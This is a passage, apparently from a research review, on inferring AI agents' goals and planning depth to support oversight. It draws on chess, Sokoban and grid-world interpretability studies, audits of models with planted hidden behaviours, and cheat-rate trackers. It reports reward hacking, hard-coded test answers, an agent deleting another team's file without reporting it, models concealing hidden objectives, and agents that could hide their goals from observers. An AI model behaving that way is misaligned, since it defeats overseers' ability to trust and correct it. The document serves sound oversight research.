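If an agent's goal is known, its behaviour can also show how far-sighted it is. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language agents designed to learn from experience as both repeatedly played three games. It measured how often players avoided tempting but short-sighted moves. In Othello, for example, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later. People became steadily more far-sighted with practice, while the agents' improvements were erratic and often temporary. The measures rely on a solver or similar program to judge which moves are good,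 so they couldn't distinguish a short-sighted player from one with a different goal.

Chess and Go engines that run an explicit search therefore do search deeper than people. The language models that Chen and colleagues tested did not, and these studies don't establish whether the agents that now complete day-long tasks do.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Chess engines usually search explicitly, but a neural network can also look ahead internally. Schut and colleagues had searched AlphaZero's network for concepts. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for future moves in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a similar engine. They turned off Leela's tree search, so the network processed each position once and gave a probability for each legal move. Without search, the network was still rated above 2600 on the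 chess website Lichess.

The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because it has calculated the mate, it should contain information about h4 before anyone has moved.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move. They copied the activations for a single square (the numbers the network had computed for it) from the altered position into the original run. If this made the network less likely to choose the right move, the square had held information the network needed.

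At the tenth layer, replacing the activations on the landing square of the third-ply move reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those on the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, cutting this one connection reduced the log odds by over 1.5. They trained a probe, a small program that reads information from activations, to identify the third move's landing square. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

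These results show look-ahead in difficult puzzles, which the researchers chose because they seemed likely to require it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests and found evidence that the network also represents the fifth ply and, faintly, the seventh. The strength of the evidence varied greatly with the type of position, so an observer can't assign this network one planning depth for every position. When Cruz disturbed the squares involved in one promising line, the network often switched to another, which suggests that it considers alternatives.

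The network can also find a winning move and then play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output didn't. The usual signs of look-ahead were still present. Most of the missed solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move.

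Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play in the later layers. To test this explanation, they changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to its opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved.

The network had found the winning line, and a separate output that predicts the result of the game rated the right move above the chosen one in 97.0% of the puzzles. Someone watching only the moves might wrongly conclude that the network was too short-sighted to see these wins, or that it valued safety more than winning.

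*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hesitation in a newer Leela network. White could give checkmate in one by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, against 35.8% for a pawn capture. The researchers found that the checkmate's probability was low because the network gave too much weight to defensive considerations involving the pawn on g2. They also found that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel.

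### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board.

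They trained probes to read, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, these directions usually trace connected routes from boxes to targets. The arrows became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before starting, apparently because the network used the extra time to improve its plan.

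Bush and colleagues tested whether these plans controlled the agent by building levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They then added a pattern meaning "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a pattern for the required direction to those at the start of the longer one.

| Plan changed | Took the longer route, depending on the layer | The same with random patterns |
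|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90.1% to 98.8% | 27.8% to 33.7% |
| The path of a box | 56.2% to 80.6% | 4.1% to 31.5% |

Rewriting the plan changed what the agent did over many steps, which is stronger evidence than the probes alone. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the plan in another such network predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. Fifty steps may be less impressive than it sounds, because crossing an empty room in Sokoban takes several steps, while every ply in chess involves a new decision.

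*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. The network stores future pushes in particular channels, each assigned to one direction. It extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and places negative values at obstacles. The connections between channels encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of a game model that its designers did not build in.

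### Why running time is a poor guide to depth

An observer can estimate a conventional engine's planning depth to some extent from how long it takes to act, because it examines more positions when it has more time. This doesn't work for the Leela network, which does the same amount of computation for every position, whether the best move depends on the seventh ply or just captures an undefended queen.

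Training can move much of an agent's work from explicit search into its network, where it is harder to observe. Sandmann and colleagues explain that Leela's network learns from games in which a tree search selected the moves, and is rewarded for matching the search's results. The network can then reach some of the same conclusions in a single pass. Learned values can also replace search entirely, as at the fork.

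Taking longer doesn't always mean planning further ahead either. The language models in the four-in-a-row study spent time writing out lines of play many moves deep, but these lines hardly affected the moves they chose.

An agent's need for time to compute sometimes changes its behaviour. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024 sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it commits to a push. An observer who assumes that every step serves a goal on the board might mistake the circling for noise or for a preference for that part of the room.

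### Maps and plans in a language-model agent

Language models that act as agents are harder to study, because researchers know less about where to look for their plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, in grids drawn as text. The model saw the whole grid and had to walk to a goal square. The researchers compared its actions with the best route and used probes to look for a map and a plan inside the model.

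In one behavioural test, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. An observer whose candidate goals included "collect keys" would count those moves as evidence for that goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't fully suppress the association. If so, the key influences the agent's actions even though nobody made it a goal, and neither planning depth nor random noise would explain the pattern.

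The probes recovered an approximate map of the grid. They labelled up to about three-quarters of the squares correctly and, on average, placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best route on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the actions that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map.

Knowing this would help with inverse planning, because an observer who uses the true map will misread an agent that has a wrong one. But the figure needs a baseline, because at least one of the four directions is correct on any map, and often two are, so some mistakes would match an inaccurate map by chance. In the most maze-like grids, where usually only one direction is correct, the figure was 37.4%.

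The agent's plans were harder to decode than those in Sokoban. Just after the agent finished reasoning, a decoder identified its next action 66.5% of the time. Decoding the next five actions in order worked best with activations from before the reasoning began, but even then it succeeded only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time. Reasoning made the next action easier to decode but made the longer plan harder to decode. The agent may have stopped representing the later steps, or represented them in a form the decoder couldn't read.

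Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the agent's behaviour by replacing activations, as Jenner and colleagues had done in chess. This had an effect only when they changed all the layers at once. So they could read a map from the network, but couldn't show that this map guided the agent.

### The gap between belief and action

An agent may also have the right information and fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this with the same model in a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate where the agent believed it was, whether it believed it had the key, and whether it believed the door was open. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the value g that it placed on each state. The gap for an action a is

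R = max_b E[g(T(s, b))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

T(s, b) is the state that action b leads to from state s, and E is the average over the states the agent thinks it might be in, weighted by its beliefs. The gap is zero if the agent takes the best action given its beliefs. Suppose the agent is 60% sure it is in one square and 40% sure it is in another. Going up is worth 2 from the first square and 0 from the second, while going left is worth 1 from either. Going up is worth 1.2 on average, so an agent that goes left has a gap of 0.2.

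Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The improvement didn't come from a clearer picture of the grid, since the probe identified the agent's exact square in 34.8% of unfamiliar states before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards. In three cases when the agent walked into a wall, it correctly said, when asked, that the way was blocked.

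The estimated values are the weakest part of this analysis. In unfamiliar states, they predicted only 29.2% of actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

The method also assumes that the agent compares only the states it can reach with its next action, so any further planning has to appear in the value of those states. If the agent walks towards the key because it needs to open the door, the method will give a high value to the squares near the key. Like the depth-1 observer at the fork, it can't distinguish wanting the key for itself from needing it to open the door.

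The researchers also interrupted the reasoning and forced a choice to find out when the agent settled on an action. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace. The second half of the visible reasoning may therefore have had little influence on the choice, which is another reason not to judge planning by the length of the reasoning.

Okcu and colleagues had more control over this agent when they edited its written reasoning than when they changed the internal features they could read. When they added a sentence asserting that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent switched to it in every case where it had given its eventual action a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. Adding an activation pattern associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding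 a random pattern did.

### From a plan to a goal

Looking inside an agent can rule out some planner models. If a probe and an intervention showed that the agent's choice at the fork depended on the third step, an observer unsure of its depth could discard depth 1. After three right turns, this would raise the probability of coins only from 0.423 to 0.594, so the observer would still need to see a diagnostic choice.

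If the observer also found the coins represented at the end of the planned route, this would favour the coin-seeking goal to the extent that a guard-avoider would be less likely to represent them. It wouldn't settle the question, because an agent may represent many things it doesn't want. For example, GPT-OSS-20B represented walls, and Leela represents its opponent's threats.

A more promising clue is where a search begins. The Sokoban network extends its routes backwards from the targets, and the attention patterns of the small network trained by Xu and colleagues suggest that it traces the route back from the endpoint. If an agent plans backwards from a state, the plan is probably meant to achieve that state. The state may still be only a means to something else, since an agent that has to open a door could plan backwards from the key. The observer would need to see whether the agent still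 headed for the key when the door was already open. Even this test can mislead, because GPT-OSS-20B was drawn to a useless key.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what task the agent was meant to perform, and that told them what to look for. Bush and colleagues decided in advance that a Sokoban player would need to represent the directions in which boxes are pushed. Jenner and colleagues knew the winning line in every puzzle. They excluded puzzles that Leela failed, because they wouldn't have known which other line it might be considering. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal has to choose what to probe for without that help, and a probe trained to read the directions in which boxes are pushed will miss a plan about anything else.

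## Uses in the oversight of AI agents

An overseer, the person or team that decides whether an AI agent may continue working, can't assume the agent's goal as the researchers in these experiments did. To rely on inverse planning, the overseer would want a probability for each goal the agent might have, a warning when none of them fits, and an indication of how much both depend on the assumed planning depth. At the fork with the coins and the guard, the shallow observer gave a confident answer with no sign that it had assumed the wrong depth.

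### A procedure and an example

The overseer could proceed in six steps:

1. List the candidate goals, including "none of these", and give each a prior.
2. Put a prior on the agent's planning depth that includes depths well beyond the observer's own.
3. Compute the posterior over goals separately for each depth, then combine the results.
4. Find or create diagnostic states.
5. Repeat the observations with the agent's search budget raised and lowered.
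6. Apply the same steps to agents trained to have known goals, and check that the answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

The studies described so far tested several of these steps separately, but none tested all six together.

Suppose an agent repairs faulty software and an automated grader tests each repair. The overseer wants to know whether the agent's goal is to repair the software or to pass the grader's tests. This is difficult because, as Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains, the two goals produce identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what its designers intended.

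In this invented case, the grader runs a quick test immediately and a thorough one overnight. A shortcut passes only the quick test. A proper repair takes longer but passes the thorough test. An agent that wants to do the task prefers the repair. An agent that wants to pass the grader's tests also prefers the repair if it looks ahead to the overnight test, but it prefers the shortcut if it looks ahead only as far as the quick one.

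The preferred action has a value of 1 and the other has a value of 0. With β = 2, the agent takes its preferred action with probability 0.881. Under "none of these", each action has a probability of 0.5. The priors are 0.45 for each of the two goals and 0.1 for "none of these", and the overseer considers short and long lookahead equally likely.

The agent makes three proper repairs. It then gets a task whose faulty grader accepts only the shortcut, even overnight, and it takes the shortcut.

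| Choices observed | Assumed lookahead | Do the task | Pass the grader | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three repairs | Short | 0.959 | 0.002 | 0.039 |
| Three repairs | Long | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 |
| Three repairs | Unknown | 0.649 | 0.325 | 0.026 |
| The same, then the shortcut | Short | 0.841 | 0.015 | 0.143 |
| The same, then the shortcut | Long | 0.117 | 0.863 | 0.020 |
| The same, then the shortcut | Unknown | 0.205 | 0.760 | 0.035 |

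After the shortcut, the combined probability that the agent's goal is "pass the grader" is 76%. The overseer should also see the separate probabilities, 1.5% if the agent has short lookahead and 86% if it has long lookahead, because they show how much the conclusion depends on lookahead. The agent's choices favour long lookahead, raising its probability from 50% to 88%.

The warning is weak. Under the wrong depth, the probability of "none of these" reaches only 14%, and it would have fallen towards zero if the agent had kept making proper repairs. This probability rises only when the listed goals predict the agent's actions badly, so it can stay low when a wrong goal predicts them well.

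McGregor, timorl and Virgo prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025) that every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. Finding a goal that fits an agent's behaviour therefore proves little unless that goal predicts the behaviour better than a model without goals. The simplest such model is random choice, and a model of the agent's habits would be harder to beat.

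#### Changing the budget and creating diagnostic states

Lowering an agent's search budget can make an ordinary task informative about its goal. If the agent can foresee only the quick test, an agent that wants to do the task still makes a proper repair with probability 0.881, while one that wants to pass the grader does so with probability 0.119. Each proper repair therefore multiplies the odds that the agent wants to do the task by 7.39, and the overseer doesn't need a faulty grader to get this evidence. Raising the budget is useful when the agent has been taking shortcuts, because any shortcuts that disappear probably happened because the agent wasn't looking far enough ahead.

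Both tests assume that changing the budget changes the agent's lookahead but not its goal. But a trained network may have learned to value repairs that pass overnight, with no search for the overseer to reduce. A language model with less room to reason may also botch a repair in a way that looks like a shortcut. Where available, probes for plans could help check whether the lookahead changed.

Developers have started to build diagnostic states into their tests. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned of such severe misalignment. It has since added a capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the agent has to find a hidden string, and misconfigured it so that it has no solution within the permitted scope. An agent whose goal is to do the task within the rules should stop and report the problem, while one whose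 only goal is to get the flag has a reason to break the rules.

Apollo Research instead separates the goals by fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that pursues the grader's approval should then change its behaviour.

Even when inverse planning clearly infers that an agent's goal is to pass the grader, passing may be only a means to another goal. OpenAI points out that a model may value a grader's approval for itself or seek it to protect another objective, for example by avoiding modification. The list of candidate goals should include these two separately, although they will predict the same actions in most tests.

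### Counting cheating and explaining it

An overseer can also count how often an agent cheats, which does not require inferring its goal. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, does this for 20 models. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, and that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

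A count like this requires no planner model and can help a company choose between two agents, but it isn't enough for deciding how to fix one. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

An agent that deleted a file another team needed may have wanted to free as many megabytes as possible, regardless of the harm to others. It may have wanted to do the job properly but failed to look far enough ahead to see how the deletion would affect the other team. Or it may have believed that nobody needed the file. More search could prevent the deletion in the second case, but not in the first.

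Inverse planning suggests a follow-up test in which the agent can see the harm without looking ahead. For instance, a message could say that deleting the file will stop the other team's work. If the agent still deletes it, short-sightedness and ignorance become much less likely explanations.

Low rates of cheating also need interpretation. In the example with the overnight test, an agent that wants to pass the grader and looks far enough ahead makes proper repairs 88% of the time. Proper repairs are evidence against that goal only in scenarios where cheating would have served the goal better, given how far ahead the agent actually plans.

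To count how often agents cheat, the UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to read their reasoning and actions and label any cheating. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

### Recovering the objectives of language models

Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to recover the objectives of language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. If the researchers choose the reward model themselves, they can compare it with the reward that IRL recovers.

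In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They paired replies from before and after this training and looked for a reward function that scored the later replies higher. The recovered functions identified toxic text with accuracies of 84.2% and 88.5%. This was slightly better than the reward model used in training, so the functions were good toxicity detectors but not exact copies of that model.

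In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a probability distribution over reward functions. They used models of up to 8 billion parameters and gave the observer the same kind of paired replies. For the larger of their two Llama models, the inferred reward favoured the trained model's reply in 77.3% of pairs when the objective was to avoid toxicity and in 72.9% when it was to be helpful, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

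They update the distribution over five rounds of data and treat its narrowing as evidence that less ambiguity remains. But a distribution can also narrow around a wrong answer, as it did at the fork. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the distribution was far narrower after five rounds than after one, yet accuracy was about the same (75.2% after five rounds and 76.0% after one).

Bou and colleagues found better support by training new models with the inferred rewards. The model trained with the reward inferred after one round avoided toxicity by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained with rewards from later rounds wrote fluently and reduced toxicity about as much as a model trained with the original reward.

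The spread of the distribution can also serve as a warning. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, and the variance of the inferred reward identified the affected replies with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58.

#### Reward as a ratio of probabilities

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the standard theory of RLHF, in which training shifts a model towards rewarded replies but penalises it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If training fully succeeds, the reward for a reply τ to a prompt x is

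R(x, τ) = β log [π_E(τ | x) / π_0(τ | x)] + C(x)

Here π_0 and π_E are the probabilities of the reply before and after training, β is the strength of the penalty, and C(x) is the same for every reply to that prompt. If training makes one reply four times as likely and leaves another unchanged, the first reply's reward is higher by β log 4, or about 1.39β.

The method needs only samples from the two models. It mixes one reply from the trained model with four from the earlier one and trains a reward function to identify the trained model's reply. Beigi and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models, and the recovered rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones. They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 compared these with the original trained models and preferred the new ones 48% of the time, a nearly even split.

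Beigi and colleagues need roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of cheating to find which parts of a reward encourage it. They acknowledge that this limits the method when nobody has anticipated the form of cheating. *Learning from Failures* (2025) instead focuses on pairs of replies where the inferred reward is uncertain or wrong, much as an overseer would focus on diagnostic states.

These results show that an observer can recover much of a training objective if it can compare the trained model with the version from before training. They provide little evidence about deep planners, because Bou and colleagues and Beigi and colleagues both score a whole reply at once. Bou and colleagues explicitly treat the reply as a single choice, since long-term consequences often don't matter in a one-turn exchange.

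When an agent takes a thousand actions to complete a task, an observer that applied the formula to each action separately would assign a high reward to every preparatory step that training had made more common. Like the depth-1 observer, it would mistake means for ends.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

In the IRL experiments, the researchers knew what kind of objective to look for. Audits of models with planted objectives test whether an auditor can find one without that knowledge. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. Some favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and others faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers.

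The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one further tool at a time.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
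| Opening words that the model's reply must start with | 51.6% |
| Changes to the model's activations intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

For the three most successful tools, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without the helper, they did no better than chat alone. Access to the models' internals improved results on some of the easier models but never matched the best of these tools overall.

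Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. An overseer who calibrated only on the easiest group would therefore be far too confident about the hardest.

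The auditors often had the evidence but didn't think of the right hypothesis. When one tool examined the internals of a model that hard-coded test answers, it found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. An observer with "pass the tests without solving the problem" on its list of hypotheses would have known what to check.

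Sheshadri and colleagues also describe an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. Most of the behaviours in their own study are habits that show up within a conversation or a piece of code. The auditors didn't have to interpret a long plan, so the success rates measure how well they could form and test hypotheses, not how well they could infer goals from plans produced by deep search.

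An auditor may be able to work from a model's weights alone, without watching it act. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra, an OpenAI model, had only the weights of small language models and could not run code. In all ten runs, it flagged a model that researchers had trained on poisoned data from the start, and in seven it flagged one poisoned by later fine-tuning. However, finding evidence of tampering is easier than identifying a goal, and these models were far smaller than those an overseer would need to inspect.

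### Language models as observers

A language model can also act as the observer and choose the agent's goal from a list. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, that had about 14 candidate goals on average. The models saw 10% to 100% of the agent's actions and had to give each goal a probability.

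The researchers compared them with a conventional program that counts landmarks, which are actions that any agent must take to reach a particular goal. The program ranks each goal by the share of its landmarks already among the observed actions. The table shows how often the true goal came first or tied for first.

| Observer | 10% of actions | 50% of actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
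| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B's apparent lead when there is little evidence came largely from naming several goals as joint favourites. Given 10% of the actions, it named 4.9 on average, while the landmark program named 1.3. After allowing for ties, the landmark program was more precise (39.4% against 27.6%).

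GPT-4o did no better with all the actions than with a tenth of them, which suggests that it relied on what it expected agents to want. Its explanations often contradicted its probabilities, so an overseer couldn't use them to check its answers. The prompt made all the models give probabilities before explaining them, and Gusmão and colleagues suggest that reasoning first might help. OpenAI has released much stronger models since the test.

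Neither kind of observer had to simulate the agent's search. The landmark program needs no assumption about planning depth, provided that the agent eventually reaches its goal. That makes it attractive for monitoring deep planners, but only where goals have distinctive landmarks. Chess has few, because a game can be won in so many ways that hardly any particular move is compulsory.

### The cost of simulating a deeper agent

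When landmarks aren't enough to identify the agent's goal, the observer may have to repeat the agent's planning for each candidate goal. Gusmão and colleagues note that recognising goals this way is, in the worst case, as hard as planning. An overseer able to do that much search might reasonably do the task without the agent.

An overseer doesn't have to check every action. If they have a trusted copy of the agent's search program and can set its goal, they can test ten goals on 1% of the agent's decisions with a tenth of the computation the agent used. This helps only if that 1% includes states where the goals would lead to different actions, and finding those states may itself take some search.

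A copy of the agent is harder to use when the agent is a trained network, because the network may have no separate goal to change. The copy could also keep the goal that the overseer is trying to detect.

Using the agent's own scores may take less computation, as it did in the Falcon experiments, because they already reflect its search. Beigi and colleagues' formula makes similar use of the probabilities of a language model's replies before and after training. Scores show how strongly the agent prefers an action, but the overseer still has to work out why.

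### Missing goals and shared first steps

The overseer's list of candidate goals may not include the agent's true goal, and a "none of these" option can show only that it is missing. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to find new candidates. It uses a language model to write reward functions as code and improves them by comparing them with an expert's behaviour. An overseer could read the code and add the goal it describes to the list.

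A longer list of candidate goals makes it more likely that some elaborate goal will fit the agent's actions by chance. The impossibility theorems describe the extreme case, in which every goal fits. The overseer should therefore test a new goal on actions that weren't used to propose it, preferably in a new environment or at a different search budget.

Different goals can also share early steps. An agent that wants to repair a program and an agent that wants only to pass its tests will both begin by reading the code and running the tests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer also had difficulty telling goals apart early in the maze. Gusmão and colleagues' results for 10% of the actions don't measure early recognition, because those actions came from anywhere in the plan. An agent that anticipates the observer may also choose actions that reveal little about its goal.

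The overseer can still act while uncertain about the agent's goal. Suppose manually reviewing the repaired software carries a loss of 1, and releasing it without review carries a loss of 50 if the agent's goal is only to pass the grader. The review is worthwhile if the probability of that goal is above 2%. After three proper repairs, an overseer who assumes short lookahead estimates this probability at 0.2% and skips the review, while one who treats the lookahead as unknown estimates it at 32.5% and carries out the review.
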